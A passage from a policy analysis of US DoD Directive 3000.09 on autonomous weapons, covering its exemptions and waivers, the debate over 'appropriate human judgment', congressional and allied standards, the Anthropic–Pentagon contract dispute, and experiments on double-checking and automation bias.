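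The exemptions for supervised defence are broader than they were in 2012. The 2012 version covered only weapons on board a crewed platform or guarding a staffed installation. The 2023 version adds networked defence, in which the weapon may be away from what it defends, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The exemption for uncrewed craft is the hardest to justify. Supervised defence of a warship is defended on the grounds that sailors may die while someone waits for approval, but an uncrewed boat has no sailors. This exemption also doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. If one in 100 intended engagements is a mistake, supervision is the better default only if a wrongful shot does less than 99 times as much harm as a missed threat. Killing a fishing crew could easily do more than 99 times as much harm as losing an empty boat. The Pentagon might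 reply that losing an uncrewed vessel can endanger the forces that rely on it. That is sometimes true, but the three officials could approve particular systems for that reason, so it seems a weak reason to exempt the whole group.

The 2023 version also omits the 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets if they lose communications. This probably has little practical effect, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode and so needs the senior review. But designers no longer have an explicit duty to ensure that a lost link can't cause this behaviour by accident. They have only the general duty to minimize failures, though the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

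### Three weapons under the directive

A crew can fire a missile at a chosen ship, an automatic system can defend a crewed ship against missiles, and a munition can search for a particular model of tank.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a chosen ship | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Automatic missile defence of a crewed ship | The system | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because of the exemption for local defence |
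| Munition that searches for a model of tank | The munition | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

Suppose the missile flies at 280 metres per second toward a ship 100 kilometres away. It arrives after about six minutes, and in that time a ship moving at 15 metres per second can travel more than 5 kilometres. The missile switches on its seeker near the end of the flight and homes in on what it finds. The directive still classes it as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the chosen target. A ferry that happens to sail into the seeker's view does not change the missile's class. But if a crew fired the same missile toward a stretch of sea in the hope that it would find something, no operator would have selected a target.

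Under DoD Directive 3000.09, a ship's defence system that can select and fire at targets on its own counts as autonomous even while an operator watches it. It is exempt from the directive's senior review if it protects a crewed ship and fires only at materiel, such as incoming missiles. The exemption would no longer apply if the Navy wanted the system to fire at swimmers near the hull, because they are people.

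The tank-hunting munition is autonomous because its operator has chosen only a model of tank, which does not count as a target group. Giving a supervisor an abort button would not exempt the munition from the review, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. If the munition sent back an image and waited for an operator to choose the tank, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review.

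The directive is less clear about the many drones that could operate in either autonomous or semi-autonomous mode. Its policy section requires the review for any weapon with both modes, but the flowchart exempts a weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. If a drone carries software for independent attacks but its buyers plan to leave that software off, their intent seems to determine whether the drone needs review. Commanders may not later switch to the autonomous mode without approval, but this safeguard is an order, which someone could bypass by changing the drone's settings.

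The 2023 glossary also defines "target selection", one of the terms on which the classes depend, less clearly than before. The term used to mean the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and it now means the "identification" of a target for engagement. The old wording made it clearer that selection is a decision, which matters because software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets but may not select them.

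### Waivers

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four under secretaries or officers who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. A waiver therefore takes two people, the requester and the deputy secretary, while the normal process requires three signatures at each stage. The clause does not bar an official from seeking a waiver to get around a colleague's refusal to sign, so it weakens each reviewer's veto as well as saving time. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver may last.

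The 2023 version dropped the 2012 version's ban on waiving the legal review that accompanied the senior review. This change has limited effect because a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. The waiver clause does not cover that requirement, the design standard or the testing requirements. A weapon with a waiver must still allow appropriate human judgment, but the three officials do not have to verify that it does.

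### The argument over "appropriate"

The US government has defended the vagueness of its standard as deliberate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it called "appropriate" a flexible term, arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function of one weapon. Comparing approval with supervision supports this argument, because the better default can change with the situation, even for a single ship.

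Since leaving the Pentagon, Horowitz has continued to argue for thinking about autonomy in degrees. He and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, not just whether it is autonomous. CSIS's proposal to extend the definition to targeting software also suits an adaptable standard, since a level of control written for drones might make little sense for a program that ranks targets. Just Security similarly favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

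Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the directive never defines the standard. The glossary defines terms as technical as "state transition matrix", but not human judgment or appropriate levels of it. Two reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same munition without either misreading the directive. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch has warned that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control, increasing harm to civilians and reducing accountability. Her comments, which appeared in Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, were about changes in a draft United Nations text, but the same worry applies to a national standard.

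The defenders are right that one level of control can't suit all weapons, but that doesn't explain why the Pentagon publishes no level for any of them. It could keep the general standard and still state the longest search time, largest area or shortest veto window it considers appropriate for a given class of weapon. Reviewers must already make some such judgment about each weapon they approve. If the Pentagon published even a few of those judgments, with the sensitive details removed, outsiders could begin to tell whether reviewers have ever used the "appropriate" standard to rule anything out.

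### "Always in the loop"

Officials often describe a stricter policy than the one in the directive. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story that NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But the directive allows weapons to do both, and automatic ship defences are designed to do so.

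The statement may still be accurate, since "critical operational decisions" could mean switching a weapon on, and "AI" could exclude older automatic systems that follow fixed rules. Either reading makes it much less reassuring. A description of current practice also doesn't limit what the armed forces may do next year.

A dispute with the AI company Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using fully autonomous weapons. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The guarantee on weapons would have added little restriction if the directive had already required a person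 to approve every attack.

The targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 is more explicit about future autonomy. It describes AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision drew on several years of exercises, wargames and other lessons. The military has not released the revision, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

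The doctrine doesn't override the directive. It sets out how commanders should choose targets, and its chapter on the future is a forecast. A new weapon of the kind that chapter describes would still need the senior review unless an exemption or a waiver applied. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, described a similar future at a conference. He said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. This requirement is close to the directive's test, and it places the human judgment before the attack begins.

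### Reports to Congress

Congress has not required a person in the loop either, but it has used three successive annual defense acts to get more information. The fiscal 2024 act requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. The final draft set a deadline of 31 December 2025 for the first report. The secretary of defense decides which earlier periods the first report covers, and each later report covers the period since the one before, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The reports may have a classified annex, so the public may never see the most informative parts.

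The act for fiscal 2026 adds a requirement that the defense secretary notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. According to the statutory text in AGORA, the notice is due within 30 days of the waiver and must include the rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. This makes it harder to use waivers routinely without anyone outside the Pentagon noticing. But Congress learns of a waiver only after it is issued, when troops may already have been using the weapon for up to a month. The committees can hold hearings or try to cut off funds, but these provisions give them no power to stop the waiver.

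### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Under his memorandum, NSPM-11, the new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and making sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

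The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, so it neither protects the directive's central phrase nor orders its removal. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition doesn't require anyone to approve an attack in advance. A supervisor on the loop can satisfy it, and perhaps so can a commander who corrects a weapon after seeing what it hit.

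A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty update. The letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about faster fielding, compressed testing and less human judgment. It asked six questions, with a deadline of 26 June:

1. How will the new version prevent friendly fire, including from the recommendations of AI targeting software?
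2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries would exploit accidents to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights in allied countries?
3. How will it balance speed against the danger that an enemy manipulates a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
5. Does the Pentagon brief allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often?
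6. Which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm from these systems?

The question about manipulation is especially useful because it covers wrongful attacks that an enemy might try to cause, and testing against random errors reveals little about that risk. But none of the six questions directly addresses whether the senior review will remain in place or whether the exemptions will grow.

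The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report. There was still no public report of one in early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. If Hegseth has changed the directive without publishing the result, the 2024 act still requires him to tell the defense committees. Congress may act first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the full Senate had not taken up that year's defense bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

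When a new version appears, the phrase about human judgment will probably get the most attention, but the Pentagon could keep it and still loosen the policy considerably. It could extend the exemptions for defence to cover attack, replace "materiel targets" with "targets", reduce the three signatures to one, or let a weapon continue after merely seeking an operator's input.

Hegseth's approach to counter-drone weapons gives some indication of his priorities. In a November memo, he instructed officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Vincent's article does not mention Directive 3000.09, and supervised systems that defend a base against drones would usually be exempt from the directive's senior review. But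 under the memo, every refusal counts as a risk, even one that prevents a mistake. Unless officials also record the approvals that turn out badly, the figures will make caution look worse than it is.

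## Written rules: other standards for human control of weapons

Draft US laws, allied policies and United Nations proposals all call for some form of human control over autonomous weapons. They differ on who must decide what and when, what power that person has to stop an attack, and what record must be kept. Most are clearer about who is responsible than about when that person must act, and almost none requires a second person.

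### The Senate committee's text

The most detailed standard is in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Armed Services Committee's draft of the defense act for fiscal 2027. It would put the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment into law and specify what a weapon must allow people to do:

- operators can supervise the weapon during its mission
- commanders or operators can intervene or end the use of force at all stages
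- a fail-safe lets people take manual control if the weapon is degraded, jammed, deceived or otherwise under attack
- operators get enough information about the weapon's status and decision logic to understand and control it
- the Pentagon keeps records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, so that investigators can review an attack afterwards

All of this applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". The first three requirements also apply only "when appropriate given system design". The second condition could make these requirements weakest for the weapons people control least. For example, nobody can supervise or recall a munition that has no data link, so its maker could argue that supervision isn't appropriate to its design.

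The fail-safe has a similar problem. An operator can't take manual control of a distant drone when the link is jammed, and the committee does not specify what the drone should do instead. A rule requiring the drone to hold fire would be clearer.

The records would be more useful because, if they include times, they could show how often a supervisor reviewed an attack before it was too late to stop it. That is the most important number for comparing supervision with approval. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of this language comes from a bill by U.S. Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Kelly's bill would require the military to report cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent, even if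 it never attacked. The reports would therefore cover errors that supervisors caught as well as those they missed. The Pentagon would brief Congress on the trends in secret twice a year.

The committee also sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment". Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. Despite their name, the levels classify weapons by danger and don't specify how much judgment a person must exercise.

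### One signature and wider exceptions

Under the Senate text, the under secretary for research and engineering, or a designee, would verify a weapon before development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would only be consulted. The Arms Control Association describes this as writing the directive's review into law, but the directive requires three officials to approve at each stage. The Pentagon could keep the three approvals as its own policy, but the law would not require them.

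The committee's review would be stricter in other respects. It would start before prototyping, and each verification would expire after three years, so a weapon whose software had changed gradually would eventually need another review. Weapons that the Pentagon exempted under the directive would also need verification, unless one of the new exceptions covered them.

Those exceptions are broad. The directive exempts supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks if they protect staffed bases or crewed craft, whereas the Senate text would exempt them whatever they protect, provided they target only materiel. The directive's exemptions remove only the senior review, while the Senate's would also remove the new duties on supervision, intervention and records. A separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply.

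The committee based this section on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but weakened it. The bill called for "continuous and rigorous" human oversight, which the committee changed to "appropriate". The bill would have exempted a weapon without continuous monitoring only if the defense secretary found it safer than supervised alternatives and none of the four congressional defense committees objected within 30 days. The committees' veto might not have survived in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber of Congress can't overturn executive decisions by itself. The Armed Services Committee replaced this exemption with one for weapons that home in on a target a person has individually chosen.

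### The House text and the state of the bills

The House Armed Services Committee left far more to the Pentagon. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the committee's version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy must include procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. This addresses who is responsible better than the Senate text does, but one person could hold all three roles.

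Neither version is law. The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 in July. The Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9, but a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed that month, and Greenberg Traurig reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then write the next bill, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. He could restore the stronger wording, but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

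Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate version doesn't address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use them. They suggest that a detailed law should expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to correct rules that proved too rigid. But the protections would also lapse if Congress could not agree on a replacement.

### Second approvers and second sources

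The Senate committee's section on autonomous weapons does not require even one person to approve each attack, let alone two. As the House committee prepared to revise its draft, ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged Congress to give members of the armed forces final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), would require accountable individuals and a clear chain of command for each weapon that uses AI to recommend or engage targets. This would establish who is responsible for an attack without adding a check beforehand.

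A bill by three House members would require a second source of information instead of a second person. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This could protect better than a second signature from an officer who sees the same software's output, but only if the second source is independent of the first. If the software found a target in a satellite image, the same image may also mislead an analyst who checks it.

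The bill's general rule is weaker. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of AI weapons, so oversight without approval could be enough. Missile defences would be exempt.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposes a second approver for some strikes. In its scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to authorize a strike that an ally's software has recommended, and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. A second authority would also have to agree to strikes above a set level of risk to civilians, or on targets that a partner's system recommends. Each unit would choose the threshold, the second person's rank and the longest delay that person may cause. The safeguard depends heavily on whether the strike may proceed when that delay runs out. If it may, the second person has only a veto, and strikes will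 go ahead when that person is too busy to respond.

### Meaningful human control and the allied formulas

The main alternative to "appropriate human judgment" is "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user with accurate information about the weapon, the purpose and the surroundings. They added that people must be able to judge and intervene in time, and that someone must be accountable.

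Meaningful human control is meant to require both judgment and control, because a person can have one without the other. A pilot who carefully picks a target and fires a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but keeps no control. An operator can also have control without exercising judgment, for example by pressing "approve" every few seconds without looking.

Article 36 wanted this control over every individual attack. In the law of war, one attack can involve many shots at several targets, so this requirement may be less strict than it sounds. If a commander sends 20 drones against an armoured column, a single decision might cover all of them. Supporters of the phrase disagree about how much one decision can cover, which has helped it attract wide support but makes it hard to turn into a rule.

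Forty-two states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2025, according to The Cove. Australia, which has sided with the United States and Britain in those talks, was not among them.

Britain's military AI rules call for "appropriate human oversight", and its broader policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. In practice, the British standard is therefore close to the American one, despite its stronger wording.

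NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They contain little about attacks because they cover all military AI, including logistics software. They also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but this helps only after someone has noticed the behaviour.

| Standard | Who decides | About what, and when | Power to stop | Record |
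|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | Commanders and operators | Use of force, at no fixed moment | At all stages, if it suits the design | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions |
| House committee | Commanders or operators whom the Pentagon can identify | Authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force | Someone is responsible for ending it | Left largely to the Pentagon |
| Britain | A person whose role depends on the context | The weapon's limits beforehand, or the attack itself | Depends on the context | Not part of the formula |
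| NATO | People with clear responsibility | Any military use of AI | People can switch the system off | Systems must be open to review |
| Meaningful human control | An informed user | Each attack, while there is time to judge | Timely intervention | Enough to hold someone accountable |

The Cove article calls the American, British and NATO formulas siblings because they all rest on the same law, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. But the formulas imply different procedures and training. Australia has not chosen between them in published doctrine, so in practice its commanders follow whatever standard an ally has built into the targeting software.

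### Whether the standard should be binding

Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. They left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so a single government can block the result.

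Supporters of a treaty argue that a national policy protects people only as long as the government wants it to. President Trump's order to rewrite the directive within 90 days shows how quickly a policy can change. A shared rule would also reduce the fear that restraint gives an enemy an advantage, and it would spare allies the uncertainty that Australian commanders face. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. Its proposal would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of other autonomous weapons, and require that people be able to supervise them and intervene in time.

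The US government answers that the law of war already applies to every attack, whatever weapon is used. In a 2018 paper it argued that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians, so a ban could lead to more deaths. It also objects to "control" as the standard, because it cares more about whether a weapon does what its commander intends. A homing missile that reliably hits the chosen ship may be safer than an unguided shell, even though its operator does less.

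The strongest practical objection to a treaty is that it would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles but can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person approved its last attack, and an operator may be able to change the drone's mode in software. Mandatory records would help, though states would be reluctant to show them to rivals.

The US argument is strong against a rule requiring a person to approve every shot, because such a rule would disable many missile defences. It is weaker against the Red Cross proposal, which sets different rules for different weapons. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but sets no limit on how long a munition may search or how large an area it may cover. A treaty could add such limits without defining "meaningful".

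### Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Governments have agreed more easily about nuclear weapons. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. This policy doesn't forbid anything specific. The Senate's 2027 draft would ban using AI for any decision to initiate "the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute allowed it. Four members of Congress from both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023.

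Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement did not define control or provide a way to check compliance. In 2022, Britain and France had joined the United States in a broader commitment to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Britain also promises that its political leaders will keep control of its nuclear weapons, however it uses AI in the systems around them.

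The word "informing" matters because a leader who decides alone can still depend on software to warn of an attack. If the software misidentifies a satellite launch as a missile and a president trusts the warning and orders retaliation, humans have kept control only in the narrow sense that a person made the decision. The Senate's ban covers the decision but not the warning. The committee also left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

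All these commitments require a human decision, but one human is enough. They leave the president's sole authority as it was.

### Whether a supplier may refuse

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about a different kind of second consent, a company's consent to how its product is used. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes" without exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a risk to the military supply chain.

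The case for the Pentagon's position is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, within the law. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and those executives don't see the intelligence or the target. A commander also needs to know that software will work in a crisis. If each supplier added its own conditions, a contract the planners had never read might determine whether a lawful operation could go ahead.

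The case for Anthropic is that a company is free to choose what it sells and may know better than its customer where its product is unreliable. A limit written into a contract is also predictable, unlike a soldier's refusal at the moment of launch. The Pentagon can read the terms, reject them and buy elsewhere. The worry about failure in a crisis applies more to software that declines a task during an operation than to contract terms both sides knew beforehand.

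A supplier's refusal is an independent safeguard because the company is outside the chain of command. But it applies to a whole category of use, without separating good attacks from bad ones. It also fails if a competitor agrees. If five companies could supply a system and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing an improper use, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 3%. Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to speed up the adoption of models from multiple vendors, which makes any single refusal matter less.

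Punishing one company can also make other companies' decisions less independent, because they see what happens when a company refuses, so the court cases matter beyond Anthropic. On 27 August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that invoking national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government was expected to appeal.

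Her ruling limits how the government may respond to a refusal, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms or buy its software. Anthropic was also still challenging a designation made under a different statute, in a case before the federal appeals court in Washington. That court had declined in April to suspend the designation, and at a hearing in May two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

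Congress could resolve much of the dispute by setting the limit itself, since "all lawful purposes" would then exclude whatever the law forbade. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) presents the Senate draft as a way to do this. But the draft bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force only when "appropriate levels of human judgment" are absent. The Pentagon already accepts that standard, which allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own, so the ban would not give Anthropic the guarantee it wanted.

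## Experiments: second checkers and people supervising automated systems

Swain and Guttmann's figures for dependence are based largely on judgment, but experiments can measure how much two people's errors overlap. A researcher plants an error, such as a wrong dose or a false instruction from a computer, and compares how often one person catches it with how often two people do. Most participants have been nurses, pilots or students, so applying the results to weapon crews takes some care.

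### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells or shows the second what to expect, as the assembler did with the torque in Swain and Guttmann's factory.

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three as good. One of those linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and one measured only whether nurses followed the rule. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) found three quantitative studies that reported modest falls in errors, but they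 also thought the evidence insufficient to show whether double-checking works.

The largest trial in the 2019 review dates from 1992. Three Australian wards for elderly patients followed different schedules of single and double checks for 46 weeks, and nurses gave about 129,000 doses. There were 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, or 29% fewer. If the second nurse had independently repeated the work with the same error rate, fewer than one dose in 100,000 would have gone wrong. The measured benefit lies between what Swain and Guttmann call high and complete dependence. Part of the gap between the measured error rate and the rate expected from independent checks may come from mistakes that no second nurse had a chance to catch. The error count is also uncertain because the researchers relied on voluntary incident reports for some types of error.

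A trial with 5,238 insulin injections at first looked more favourable to double-checking, with 28% lower odds of an error in the double-check group. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the same nurses giving many of the injections. They had also counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group and from medical records in the other group, which probably made double-checking look more effective than it was.

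In a simulation, 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a mock patient while researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Single checks caught the wrong dose 9% of the time and the wrong drug 54% of the time. Double checks caught them 33% and 100% of the time. Two nurses checking independently at the single-check rates would have caught them 17% and 79% of the time, so the pairs did better than two independent checks would. But the double-check group was giving insulin, which nurses know to be dangerous, while the single-check group was giving a sedative. The difference in drugs may explain much of the result, and chance could explain some of it because the sample was small.

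None of these trials shows how nurses usually carry out the second check. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with single checks. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

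Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. They may have asked for help when something looked doubtful, or careful nurses may do more optional checks. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations, and it included too few independent checks to test whether they work.

Nurses have understandable reasons for priming each other. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the obstacles, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. A nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Participants in the simulation exercise *Opioid Room of Horrors*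 performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check, even though they were being observed.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which campaigns against drug errors, replied to the 2019 review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. It argued that a lack of good studies is no reason to abandon independent checks. That seems right, since the evidence against primed checks is much stronger than the evidence against independent ones. But a hospital that looked only at signatures would have concluded that its rule was working, and an armed force could make the same mistake if it audits a two-person rule by counting signatures.

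### Second inspectors who can and can't see the first one's answer

In laboratory studies, researchers can control what the second checker knows. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched blurred images for a letter E among similar-looking Fs, a task that imitates reading mammograms. Only one image in ten contained an E.

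The first experiment had 60 participants. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. The second inspector could not see the first one's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%. Two people working independently, each finding 40%, would together have found about 64%.

The pairs beat that figure because their members each found somewhat more targets, about 50% for first inspectors and 46% for second inspectors, although this difference could be chance. At those rates, pairs whose members missed targets independently would find 73%. The actual pairs found 71%, which implies only slight dependence, roughly between Swain and Guttmann's low and moderate levels, as one would hope from two strangers who never communicated and whose results Cymek combined afterwards. Adding the second inspector about doubled the search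 time and raised false alarms from 1.6 to 3.0 per 320 images.

In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner but that a script had placed. The script marked images correctly for the first three-quarters of the session, then left every target unmarked in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. In the last quarter they still found 34% of the targets, close to the 36% that people working alone found. Seeing a reliable partner's marks did not make them noticeably worse at finding what the partner had missed.

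The script never marked a harmless letter as a target, so the experiment tested whether a second person notices a missed target. It provides little evidence on whether they would reject a false identification, which is the second approver's main job when a colleague proposes a bad attack.

Earlier experiments that Cymek describes found more problems. In a simulated chemical plant, people who had other work to do checked much less when they could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, but not when the ratings were hidden. People who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing, and it is the shirking that Sagan warned about. A busy officer who sees that a respected superior has already approved a target is in much the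 same position as the people who checked less.

### Two people and an automated aid

Supervising a machine adds a third source of error. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, distinguished two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, as a supervisor might miss a bad engagement. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as an approver might when accepting a false target.

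In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka first compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, and those without it missed 0.2.

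On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. They still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 without it. The aid prevented many ordinary mistakes but caused a smaller number of new ones, mostly when the aid itself failed.

The next study tested whether a second person would help. Of its 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" tracked the target and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had a sheet of multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Over four flights, the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

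Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions (commission errors). A second crew member had no significant effect on either. If each person had independently missed 31% of the events, about the overall average, pairs would have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. Independence would also have cut commission errors from 3.25 to about 1.8. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) published the same conclusion, that crews and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

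A non-significant result doesn't prove that the second person made no difference, but the experiment would probably have detected a benefit as large as two independent checkers should provide. The design may have understated how useful a trained colleague would be, because the co-pilots were new to the task, had arithmetic to do, and had to tell the pilot what they saw before the pilot could act on it. But a second supervisor in a command post often has other duties too, and no separate stop button.

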